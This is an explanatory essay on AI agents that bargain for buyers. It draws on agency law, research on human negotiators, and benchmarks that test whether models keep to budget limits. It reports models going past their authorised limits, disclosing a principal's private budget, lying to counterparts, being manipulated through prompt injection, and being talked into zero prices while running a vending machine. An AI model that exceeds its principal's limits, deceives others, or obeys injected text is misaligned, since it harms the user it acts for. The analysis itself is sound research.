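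Commissions can also make an agent refuse too often. Suppose its maker earns 5% of whatever buyers spend when the agent sends them to the shop. The agent finds a sound laptop at $540, with no plan attached, and correctly warns the buyer that it has no warranty and that used batteries often fail. She goes to the shop instead, giving up $20 of surplus, and the maker earns $30.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by Noam Kolt, adds that an agent can fail its user in other ways, such as deceiving her or using her confidential information for marketing. A notice from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents From Becoming the Most Sophisticated Snake Oil Salesmen Yet?”*, says a study from the University of Washington and Princeton found that AI agents were more likely to suggest expensive products and payday loans once advertising was involved. This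 finding concerns recommendations rather than bargaining, but an agent that favors an expensive laptop when recommending one may also favor it when buying.

Section 8.02 of the Restatement forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents. Under § 8.06, the agent must first tell her every material fact it knows or should know, and her consent must concern a specific act or an expected type of act. She would hardly learn from a line like "we may receive commissions" in the terms of service that the same item was available for $25 less.

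These rules apply only if the law treats the company as her agent, and it may not. DeMott describes a case about Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service, where customers bid for a hotel room without knowing which hotel they would get. If a customer bid $150 and Priceline could get a room for $110, it kept the $40 on top of its stated fee without telling customers. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that Priceline was not their agent, partly because customers had no control after bidding over how Priceline got the room or what it paid. The laptop buyer can message her agent while it haggles, so she has a better argument than Priceline's customers did. Even so, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty on AI companies without new legislation. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider at the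 user's expense.

They also argue that disclosure isn't enough, because the user can't see the options the agent passed over. One of their examples is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which doesn't tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against others. They offer no evidence that it has steered anyone wrongly, though a user would find that hard to detect without a record of the alternatives.

FINRA's approach may help here. It allows brokers to accept payments for sending their customers' orders to particular trading firms, but warns that these payments must not interfere with best execution, according to a summary on Mondaq. Brokers who don't review every order must check at least every quarter whether other markets would have given their customers better results. An AI agent can record every offer it sees, so a reviewer could go through 10,000 purchases and find a pattern of $25 overcharges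 that no single buyer would notice or sue over. The reviewer would also have to check where the agent looked, because if it searched only its partners' shops, its record wouldn't show better offers elsewhere.

### Fairness to the seller

A loyal agent favors the person it represents. If the seller would take as little as $500 and the agent could get the laptop for $510, it shouldn't pay $530 just because that splits the surplus evenly. It also shouldn't tell the seller that the buyer would go up to $560, since § 8.05 protects her confidential information. If she would rather pay a fair price than the lowest one, she can tell the agent, which would then be following her wishes rather than its own.

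Her duty to deal honestly still limits what the agent may do for her. She can't authorize it to defraud the seller, because it has to follow only lawful instructions. Honesty is sometimes in her interest too. If the seller types $54 when he plainly meant $540, a court may let him cancel the sale because her agent should have noticed the error, so she gains little if the agent accepts before he sees it.

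An agent that treats the other side decently may not get her a much worse deal either. Colliander reports that the Project Swap agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those told to consider everyone's enjoyment. Those agents were swapping books for colleagues, though, who may have less to fight over than strangers haggling over a laptop. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents generally did better than cold and ruthless ones.

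The problem is harder if the same company's agents bargain for both sides. Under § 8.06, an agent with two principals in one transaction must deal fairly with each and tell each that it also represents the other. It must also tell them anything else that would reasonably affect their judgment, unless they already know it or don't want to. Read literally, that might include the seller's $500 and the buyer's $560, so both would have to agree beforehand that the company could keep those figures private.

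## Do people who bargain for others settle too readily?

The best of the four answers for the laptop buyer depends partly on which mistakes her agent makes when nobody is checking it. If it tends to accept deals it should walk away from, a hard limit or a question before each purchase will save her money. If it tends to hold out for too much, a hard limit will only make it miss more good deals, and she would do better with an agent that weighs both errors or has to report the offers it turns down. Studies of human negotiators have found both tendencies.

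### Paying to avoid an impasse

Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues (2016), in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, tested whether people would give up money just to avoid an impasse, which is a negotiation that ends without a deal. In one experiment, 561 people online chose between getting $35 while an anonymous stranger got $40, and getting $40 while the stranger got $36. Some saw these options labelled "Agreement" and "Impasse", and others saw "Option A" and "Option B".

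The first option left the participant worse off and gave the two players less in total. Most people chose the better option under either label, but the share who chose the worse one rose from about 15% when it was called "Option A" to about 30% when it was called "Agreement", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*.

Tuncel and colleagues also had people negotiate face to face, and a substantial proportion agreed to terms worse than their outside option. Dislike of an impasse influenced them more than the appeal of an agreement. Co-author Robin Pinkley says in SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015) that the participants included executives. Tuncel says in Business Insider's *Taking a new look at impasse* that experience and confidence didn't necessarily reduce the tendency to accept such deals.

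People in the labelling experiment were choosing for themselves. This is a problem for the third answer, because a user whose agent asks her to decide may also lean towards agreement. The question "Accept $590, or end the negotiation?" is close to the labels that led people to choose badly. The agent could instead ask whether she wants to buy the $590 laptop or the shop's, which presents the same choice as two purchases. She could avoid the problem altogether by setting a limit before there was any offer to accept.

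In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (2014), Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson describe two experiments with a property sale in which both parties should have walked away. Teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone. An earlier version of the paper, *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010), reports that adding a single teammate was enough to produce this effect.

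The earlier version offers two explanations. People negotiating alone may have misjudged the deal, since a teammate helped most in the role with the most information to process. They may also have wanted the counterpart to like them. Solo negotiators came across as more agreeable than teams, and negotiators who behaved more agreeably were more likely to reach a deal.

But a team that refused every offer would have got a perfect score in this sale. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of the research, reports that teams reach an impasse more often in general, partly because they reward members who act tough. Stubbornness may therefore explain some of the teams' success, though not why the harder role benefited most. *When are teams an asset in negotiation* (Cohen and Thompson, 2011) distinguishes deals over several issues, which leave room for trade-offs,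 from disputes between incompatible interests, where a team can be a liability.

Laboratory experiments may also make people look keener to agree than they are. Schweinsberg and colleagues counted 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting an impasse in the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises. Many exercises have a much wider zone of possible agreement than real sales of cars or houses, and participants may feel that the professor running the session wants a deal. Outside the laboratory, negotiations often end without a deal, as 55% did in one analysis of 25 million negotiations on eBay. The labelling experiment is less open to this criticism because both groups faced the same choice, with only the wording changed.

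### The estate agent's commission

A human agent may also settle too early because of how the principal pays them. Suppose a seller will pay a 6% commission on the sale of a house. The seller's side and the buyer's side split it equally, and the seller's agent gives half of their side's share to the firm, keeping 1.5% of the price. A buyer offers $400,000. By waiting a week or two, the agent could probably sell the house for $14,800 (3.7%) more.

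After commission, the owner would gain $13,912 from waiting, while the agent would gain $222. If the extra viewings and phone calls take $300 worth of the agent's time, the agent would rather sell now. Waiting would have to raise the price by $20,000 to make up for that time, whereas an increase of about $320 would make up for $300 of the owner's trouble.

Waiting is also risky for the agent, who earns $6,000 on a sale at $400,000 and may get nothing if the owner gives up or hires someone else. Even a 4% chance of getting nothing costs the agent $240 on average, more than the extra $222 from the higher price.

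By contrast, an agent selling their own house would keep over $14,000 of the increase after paying the others their shares. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared estate agents' sales of their own homes with the sales they handled for clients. As the commission arithmetic would predict, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for observable differences.

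Earlier studies couldn't observe every difference between agents' houses and other people's. An agent's house may have a better kitchen, or sit on a quieter part of the street. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the text attached to each property to control for such differences, and the premium on agents' homes disappeared. They concluded that the premium found in earlier studies reflected the quality of the houses rather than better bargaining.

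Lopez (2019), in *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, found a premium, but a smaller one. Sellers with an estate agent's license got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more than others, and the spouses, siblings and parents of license holders got about the same premium. Agents might try harder for relatives. Training in valuing property increased the premium and good public records reduced it, which suggests that knowing what a house is worth and when to sell it also mattered.

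The commission gives agents a clear reason to sell too soon, but the evidence that they do is weaker than the 3.7% figure suggests. These studies also concern how long to hold out for a better price, not whether to make a deal at all, and commission is an even worse guide to that second question. If the laptop buyer paid her agent 5% of the purchase price, the agent would earn $29.50 by buying at $590 and nothing by sending her to the shop, even though buying at $590 would leave her $30 worse off than the shop would, before she paid the commission.

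She could instead offer the agent a fifth of any surplus. The agent would then earn $6 for a laptop at $530 and nothing for one at $590. But somebody has to know her walk-away point to calculate the surplus.

### When agents hold out

Other experiments suggest that bringing in an agent makes a deal less likely. In *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992) compared property negotiations with and without an intermediary. Adding an agent raised both the selling price and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal. A mediator, who helps the two sides agree without representing either, didn't change the price.

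One reason agents may fail to reach a deal is that their fees come out of what the parties have to divide. Suppose the laptop buyer would pay up to $560, the seller would accept $500, and each hires an agent who charges $35 if there is a deal. The buyer can now pay at most $525 and the seller needs at least $535, so the zone of possible agreement is empty. The agents would be right to walk away, even though the buyer and seller could have made a good deal by themselves.

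Agents may give up some of their pay to keep a deal from failing. Bazerman and colleagues found that the commission was a smaller percentage of the price when the range of prices acceptable to both sides was narrower.

Agents may also bargain hard to impress the people they represent. A friend who fails to buy you a laptop can still tell you that she refused to be pushed around. Lingo, Fisher and McGinn (2012), in *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict*, summarize earlier studies in which agents used threats and pressure to show concern for their principals. They note that agents have to get along with the counterpart while staying credible to people who aren't in the room.

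An impasse isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Schweinsberg and colleagues distinguish wanted impasses, which both sides prefer to a deal, from forced ones, which only one side prefers, and unwanted ones, which leave both sides worse off. If the $590 seller has another customer and the buyer can buy from the shop instead, their impasse is wanted. If a seller would take $500 but quarrels with the buyer over $530, the impasse is probably unwanted.

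When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without a deal, 17% described a wanted impasse, 39% a forced one and 44% an unwanted one. Some of the unwanted impasses may not have been missed deals, because people rarely learn the other side's limit and may regret a deal that was never possible.

Schweinsberg and colleagues suggest that impasses caused by agents' fees are unwanted, since people who pay for an agent probably want a deal. That seems right when the parties look back on the whole affair. But once each side owes a $35 fee on any deal, walking away is better for both.

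### Lawsuits that didn't settle

Lawsuits provide a rare chance to see what happened after someone refused a deal. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) studied 2,054 civil cases in California that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. It compared the final award with the defendant's last offer and the plaintiff's last demand. A side made a "decision error" if it did no better than the settlement it had refused.

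| Who made the error | Share of cases | Average last offer | Average last demand | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |
| All cases | 100% | $111,600 | $666,800 | $536,100 |

The bottom row is an average of the others, weighted by number of cases. Plaintiffs who made an error did about $43,000 worse than the offer they had refused, and defendants who made one did $1.14 million worse than the demand they had refused.

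Plaintiffs as a group gained about $424,000 per case, before legal costs, by refusing the defendants' last offers (bottom row). Most of them lost a modest amount, and a minority won far more than the defendant had offered, so the three in five who lost by refusing were not necessarily wrong to refuse. Defendants as a group also saved about $131,000 per case, before costs, by refusing what plaintiffs demanded.

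These decision errors are also identified only in hindsight. A client who turns down $80,000 for an even chance of $200,000 may be making a good decision, but it will count as an error half the time. An insurer with thousands of cases can accept such odds, but a client with only one may not be able to, and the 61% matters more to her than the average. A laptop buyer who weighs losses heavily is in the same position on a smaller scale.

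These cases also don't show how lawyers behave in general. Most civil cases end without a trial, and nobody can find out what a settled case would have brought in court. If lawyers were talking thousands of clients into poor settlements, none of those clients would appear in the table. Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cases that settle.

Pay doesn't obviously explain the refusals either. Many American plaintiffs' lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins. Suppose the share is a third, the offer is $60,000, and a trial would bring in $90,000 on average but take $15,000 worth of the lawyer's time. The lawyer would make $20,000 by settling and an average of $15,000 by going to trial, after subtracting the value of that time. The client would get $40,000 from the settlement and an average of $60,000 from the trial. So the fee gives the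 lawyer a reason to settle too early.

Yet Kiser and colleagues associate high plaintiff error rates with the kinds of case in which contingency fees are common. The rate was 81% in medical malpractice and 53% in personal injury, compared with 44% in contract disputes. They suggest that lawyers paid on contingency may be overconfident. A client who owes no fee if she loses may also have less reason to fear a trial. She has the final say on whether to settle, so it's hard to tell whether the errors in the table are hers or her lawyer's. The lawyers' experience and law school had little to do with the error rates. The type of case and the kind of tribunal were much better predictors.

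### Why some good deals have to fail

No way of bargaining can guarantee that a perfectly rational buyer and seller will reach every deal that would benefit both, if each knows their own limit but not the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assuming that the possible limits overlap, that either party can refuse to take part, and that nobody else puts in money.

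Both sides gain by hiding their limits. A buyer who would pay $560 does better if the seller thinks she would pay only $545, and the seller has the same reason to overstate the lowest price he would accept. If their limits are close, this is enough to prevent a deal.

Suppose the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept are each equally likely to be anywhere between $500 and $600. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If each uses the best strategy against the other's, a buyer who would pay up to $560 will write $548.33. A seller who would accept $500 will write $525, so they trade at $536.67. But a seller who needs $540 will write $551.67, so they won't trade, even though any price between $540 and $560 would have suited them both.

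In this example, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would produce more total surplus. About 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail, but these have the least to gain, so only about 16% of the surplus is lost.

An agent that sometimes misses a good deal may therefore be bargaining well, since an agent that never missed one would have to concede whenever the seller held firm, and would probably pay too much. To tell whether an agent is too stubborn, a tester would have to consider both the number of failed deals and the surplus lost in them.

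A trusted go-between wouldn't solve the problem, because the proof covers procedures in which both sides report their limits in confidence. That matters if one company's AI agents bargain for both the buyer and the seller. If the company knew their true limits, it could arrange a deal whenever the buyer would pay more than the seller would accept. But if it always set the price halfway between the limits they reported, the buyer would do better to tell her own agent $545 instead of her true limit of $560, and the seller would be tempted to overstate in the same way.

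### What could carry over to software

The theorem depends on neither side knowing the other's limit, so it applies to AI agents as much as to people. Two AI agents that acted in their clients' interests and made no mistakes could still fail to make a deal between the $560 buyer and the $540 seller.

An AI agent has no use for a commission, but the company behind it may want one. A few more days of messages cost that company very little, so it has less reason than an estate agent to stop haggling early. But it would lose its whole commission if the agent sent the buyer elsewhere, so a company paid per purchase is more tempted to push a deal the buyer should refuse than to cut haggling short. Fees are also less likely to use up the surplus from a deal when the software is cheap, unless the company charges a large fee on each transaction.

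The psychological findings are harder to apply to AI agents, which have no friendship with the seller to protect. But language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so they may have learned to be accommodating. The generous swaps in Qian and colleagues' chip game fit that idea, although the models were from 2024 and the game had no outside option. If developers train an agent on the usual classroom exercises, it will get very little practice at walking away. Words such as "failed" for a negotiation without a purchase could influence a model much as "Impasse" influenced people. Researchers could test this by changing the labels.

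An AI agent might also benefit from a teammate. A second model could review each deal at little cost before the agent accepts it. But if the second model were a copy of the first and had only the same $700 budget to judge the deal by, it would probably make the same mistake.

An agent that is a little too accommodating may still do better than its user would alone. Nautilus reports that David Hunsaker and colleagues ran five studies with 5,881 Americans and found that most avoided negotiating most of the time, even when this cost them money. Such a user might have paid the first seller's full asking price, so an agent that stopped at $600 would still have saved her money, though she would have done better at the shop.

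## Do AI agents keep to a limit they have been given?

A limit, such as the laptop buyer's $560, protects her only if her agent obeys it. In experiments from 2025, several language models sometimes broke such limits. By 2026 the leading models almost never did, at least when the limit was a number in their instructions and the other side was a fairly simple program. They differed much more in how good a deal they got within the limit and in how they behaved when no deal was possible.

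### Over budget in 2025

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including vehicles, electronics and real estate. (This is not the group behind the PieArena benchmark.) Each model played both buyer and seller, against every other model and against itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also had an estimate of the wholesale cost and orders not to sell below it, while the buyer had a budget and orders to reject anything above it. The researchers counted any negotiation still unfinished after 30 rounds as a refusal.

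The experiment used five budgets for every product. For a laptop that retails at $600 and costs the shop $450, the budgets would be $720, $600, $525, $450 and $360. With a budget of $360, the buyer can't cover the shop's cost, so any deal breaks at least one agent's orders.

No buyer went over a budget that was at or above the retail price. When the budget was below the retail price, all nine models overspent at least occasionally. The table gives averages over all five budgets, so the rates for tight budgets alone were higher.

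| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest models did worst both as buyers and as sellers. When the buyer had the smallest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases. But the most reliable seller, o4-mini, was only the sixth most reliable buyer.

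GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, but this may be because it rarely agreed to deals rather than because it judged them well. As a seller, it made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales, and its later results also fit this explanation.

### Bad deals under budget

Some buyers kept to their budget and still paid more than the retail price. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models all did this to some degree when their budget was 20% above retail. In the transcripts that Zhu, Sun and colleagues examined, the overpayment often began when the seller asked how much the buyer could spend. The buyers had instructions to keep their budget private unless they had to reveal it, but many answered. The seller then based its price on the answer, and the buyer accepted.

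This is worse than the mistake of the laptop agent that treats $700 as its limit, because these agents paid more than the retail price even though it was in their instructions. The laptop agent may never have seen the shop's price.

Agents also seemed to bargain less hard when they had a larger budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since a buyer with $450 can't buy a $600 laptop without a 25% discount, so only purchases with big discounts go through. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues also noticed that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, despite orders to get the lowest price they could. That is a reason for the laptop buyer to give her agent the $560 figure and not mention the $700.

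Other buyer agents stayed too long, asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest. This happened most with weaker models on small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The user of such an agent doesn't overpay, but she waits for an answer the agent could have given her much earlier.

### A counterpart with a fixed rulebook

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for the result. TERMS-Bench, the benchmark in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces one of the models with a program whose rules are fully known.

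At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a secret limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive bargaining style. The agent being tested has its own limit and a fixed number of rounds, usually ten, to agree on a price.

A neutral simulated seller of average urgency moves about 26% of the way from its last price towards its limit each time it makes an offer. If it opened at $600 and would accept $500, its next prices would be roughly $574, $555 and $541. It concedes faster if it is urgent, and more slowly if it is aggressive or if the agent has been making large concessions. It never offers or accepts a price worse than its limit. Whether it accepts an offer within that limit is partly random, but acceptance becomes more likely as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. GPT-5.2 writes the message for each move but can't change the price or the decision.

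From the halfway point the program may also walk away, though only if the agent's latest offer falls short of the program's limit. Let *s* be that shortfall, as a share of the whole range of permitted prices, and let *t* rise from 0 at the halfway point to 1 in the last round. The chance that the program leaves is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where:

*x* = −4.5 + 30*s* + 1.5*t*

If the offer is short by a tenth of the range, the chance is about 18% in round five of ten and 43% in round nine.

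Each of 13 models went through the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In 1,200 of these, a deal could benefit both sides. The main score for those cases is the agent's average share of the available surplus, counting a missed deal as zero. If the seller would take as little as $500 and the buyer would pay up to $560, a buyer's agent that settles at $530 scores 0.5. The other 600 were no-deal cases, where the researchers counted any agreement as false. The program on the other side never breaks its own limit, so a false agreement happens only if the agent breaks its limit.

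Twelve of the 13 models made no false agreements. The other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one in 600 (0.17%). The table shows eight of the models and, for comparison, a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Agent | Share of surplus | Good deals completed | No-deal cases the agent itself ended | No-deal cases in which it went past its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
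| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 99.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.69 | 95.1% | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 99.2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.60 | 98.2% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.60 | 99.1% | 44.3% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.60 | 97.1% | 50.7% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.52 | 99.9% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.19 | 52.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple program | 0.39 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

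The laptop buyer and the $500 seller have $60 to divide, so a share of 0.69 is worth about $42 and a share of 0.19 about $11. Two agents can therefore avoid false agreements equally well and still differ by $30 on an ordinary purchase.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the cases with a possible deal by difficulty, based on factors such as how narrow the zone was and how tough the counterpart was. Every model did worse in the hardest group than in the easiest, typically by 42%. In a version with prices from a catalog of 831 Amazon products, the zone was usually about $29 wide, in a permitted range of about $1,700. None of the eleven models tested on that version made a false agreement, but GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus fell to 0.09, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 0.71.

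### Has obedience really improved?

The two studies are not a direct before-and-after comparison. In the 2025 study, both sides were language models, so both could break their orders in the same deal. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart never breaks its orders, so it often won't accept an offer that goes past the agent's limit. Only GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies, and it already had the best record on budgets in 2025.

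Zhu and colleagues' PieArena can also be compared with the 2025 study because both tested GPT-4.1. The model bought over budget in 2.18% of cases in the 2025 study. In PieArena, where it had to do at least as well as a stated outside option, it failed to comply 2.2% of the time. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and the two figures may not count quite the same thing. Still, the similar error rates for this old model suggest that the newer test isn't simply easier. Most of the other models in PieArena complied 100% of the time or close to it. The other exceptions were Grok-3 at 98.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 97.5% and ERNIE-4.5 at 95.0%.

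Most of the models in PieArena, though, had already passed its screening test for walking away. The totals don't show how many candidates failed that test, because models also dropped out for technical reasons or for failing a second exercise, a negotiation over several issues. Someone who picks a model without such a screening could easily end up with a worse one. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, only the weakest group of models often accepted contracts at a loss.

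So the improvement looks real, but it is limited to the better models. A shopping app that runs on a small model to save money may still behave like the agents of 2025.

### Offers that nobody accepted

The count of false agreements in TERMS-Bench leaves out most of the cases in which Qwen3.6-Plus went past its limit. The last column of the table shows that it did so in 37 of its 600 no-deal cases, and only one of those ended in a deal. In the other 36, the agent offered terms it had no authority to offer, and no deal followed because the terms still weren't good enough for the counterpart.

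Suppose the laptop buyer's limit is $560 and the seller's is $590. Her agent raises its offer to $575 to try to close the gap. The seller refuses, the talks end without a deal, and this is recorded as a correct result. If the seller's limit had been $570, the same agent would have bought the laptop for $575, leaving her $15 worse off than if she had bought from the shop.

Nearly all of these cases came from Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 (27 cases), GLM-5.1 (24) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (11). All 99 cases occurred where no deal was possible. That makes sense, because an agent that meets a willing counterpart has no need to go near its limit. A developer who tests an agent only on negotiations where a deal is possible will therefore probably miss the fault.

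Agents that bargained hard weren't necessarily better at keeping to their limits. GLM-5.1 got the largest share of the surplus in the deals it completed, but it went past its limit in 4% of cases where no acceptable deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro gave way quickly when a deal was possible, but almost never went past its limit when one wasn't. A buyer who saw her agent bargain hard over one laptop would therefore have learned little about whether it would keep to her $560 limit on the next.

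The simple program in the table never went past its limit because its formula doesn't allow it to. A few lines of ordinary code between the language model and the counterpart could likewise have stopped all 99 of these offers. This is good evidence for the first of the four answers, if software outside the model enforces the limit. The check has to apply to every offer the agent sends, because a check at payment comes too late if the seller has already accepted $575 and expects the buyer to keep her word.

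### Waiting for the other side to leave

In a no-deal case, an agent can end the talks itself, wait for the counterpart to leave, or continue until time runs out. In TERMS-Bench, time ran out in at most 0.1% of all negotiations for the ten models with a full breakdown. The share of no-deal cases that the agent itself ended ranged from 5.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 left in 7.5% of its no-deal cases, and the counterpart left in the rest.

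The agent scores zero whether it or the seller leaves. Staying can be sensible if the seller might be bluffing, since the agent loses only time if he isn't. Zhang and colleagues ran another version in which every round cost money and the agent had to stay solvent over a series of purchases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both slow to leave, survived every session. Grok 4.20, which left much more readily, went bankrupt in one session out of four, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

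In the 2025 study, the sellers were language models that kept talking, and some buyers kept talking with them for all 30 rounds. TERMS-Bench can't show whether newer models still do this, because the program they bargain with usually leaves first. Real sellers may not leave so soon. A shop's AI agent can send messages all week at almost no cost, and each one is another attempt to persuade the buyer's agent to exceed its limit.

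An agent can learn to walk away without giving up many good deals. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 ended about half of their no-deal cases themselves and still completed 97% and 99% of the good deals. GPT-4o-mini ended all of its no-deal cases, but it also walked out of almost half of the negotiations in which a good deal was possible. In one negotiation, it was selling an item with a minimum price of 30.9 to a buyer who would have paid up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer, and left, saying it couldn't accept a price below its minimum.

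### Missed deals

GPT-4o-mini missed 574 of its 1,200 possible deals in this way. Its user would see that it never overspends, but might take some time to notice how many good deals it turns down.

An agent can miss some good deals and still do better overall. GLM-5.1 completed every good deal available to it as a buyer but only 90% as a seller. However, its share of the surplus from completed deals was about 0.11 higher as a seller, and its average share over all possible deals, including those it missed, was still 0.04 higher. An owner with a hundred items to sell should be happy with this, but a one-in-ten chance of losing a good buyer may be too much for someone who has one car to sell and needs the money by Friday.

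Bad deals and missed deals can also come from the same weakness. In PieArena, ERNIE-4.5 had both the lowest rate of compliance with its outside option and the lowest deal rate, 78.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second lowest on both, with a deal rate of 84.3%. If models differed only in how cautious they were, those with the most bad deals should have completed the most deals overall. (A deal rate is a rough guide to missed deals, because it depends on the counterpart as well.)

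Poor arithmetic may partly explain why some models break their limits. Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model did its calculations correctly. GPT-5.2 always did, and GPT-5 nearly always did. GPT-4.1 did so 5.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0% and Grok-3 15.3%, and all three are among the four models whose compliance fell below 99%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models may be too keen to close a deal, as people often are. But an agent that can't work out what an offer is worth will sometimes accept a bad one and refuse a good one, even if it isn't too keen to close. Poor arithmetic is also easier to fix than overeagerness, because a developer can give the agent a calculator.

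More elaborate instructions don't always help. Zhu and colleagues gave the models extra steps for tracking the other side's position and planning each round. Weaker models got better results, but some made more arithmetic mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%.

An agent can also keep to its limit but lose money by ending its search too soon. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, shopping agents tended strongly to take the first proposal they received, so businesses gained far more by replying quickly than by offering something better. In the search example with sellers between $500 and $600, the laptop buyer would pay about $538 on average, including the cost of the search, instead of $532 if her agent took the first price below $560. She loses only $6, but checking whether the agent kept to her limit would not reveal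 the loss.

### What pressure does

Some of the simulated counterparts in TERMS-Bench were adversarial. They were mostly aggressive, bargained hard and sent only tense messages meant to hurry the agent. Most models got their smallest share of the surplus from these counterparts, but didn't exceed their limits more often against them. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, exceeded its limit in 6 of 100 no-deal cases against the adversarial counterparts, and in 10 of 100 against a group that included friendly counterparts and whose messages reflected their real style.

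Zhang and colleagues reran part of the benchmark with three models and removed the messages, leaving only the prices and decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 then each got about 0.04 more of the surplus on the deals they completed, or $2.40 when there is $60 to divide. The messages could contain useful hints about the counterpart's style, so a perfect negotiator would have done at least as well with them. The agents seem to have conceded too much in response to friendly messages and reacted badly to hostile ones.

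This pressure is mild, however, because the program can sound impatient but can't invent a rival buyer or claim that the user has changed her mind. Language models can, and they do mislead each other. In PieArena, another language model judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate to be 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in haggling over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling leaves more room for uncheckable claims about costs, urgency or quotes from elsewhere. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus.

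An agent with a fixed limit has some protection against being misled. If the buyer has set the limit at $560, it stays at $560 whether or not another customer is really on the way with $600 in cash. An agent that estimates her limit is easier to mislead, because a false report that the shop has sold out would raise its estimate.

Other attacks target the agent's instructions. In the competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran, entrants wrote the instructions for their own negotiating agents. Some tried prompt injection, planting text in a message in the hope that the other side's model would follow it as a command. A limit that is written only in the model's instructions is vulnerable to this attack.

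People can use ordinary conversation to talk an AI agent into acting against the goal it was given. In late 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* to make a profit, and journalists talked it into cutting its prices to zero. The case isn't a direct test of a stated limit, because making a profit is a goal and leaves room for argument about how to reach it. But the journalists could try one story after another and share what worked, which a benchmark with a scripted counterpart doesn't test. A seller who meets the same model in thousands of negotiations could do the same, and would need to find only one approach that works.

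### When the other side learns the limit

The buyers that overpaid in 2025 had revealed their budgets. TERMS-Bench can measure how much such a secret is worth. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with increasing amounts of information about the simulated counterpart, and recorded its share of the surplus each time. The results below are from the runs with messages switched on. They are also converted into dollars for a seller's agent facing the laptop buyer, supposing the seller would take as little as $500 and the buyer would pay up to $560.

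| What GPT-5 knew about the counterpart | Share of surplus | Gain out of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it could infer from the talks | 0.52 | $31 |
| The rules the program follows | 0.57 | $34 |
| The rules, its type, its urgency and its style | 0.62 | $37 |
| All of that and its limit | 0.97 | $58 |

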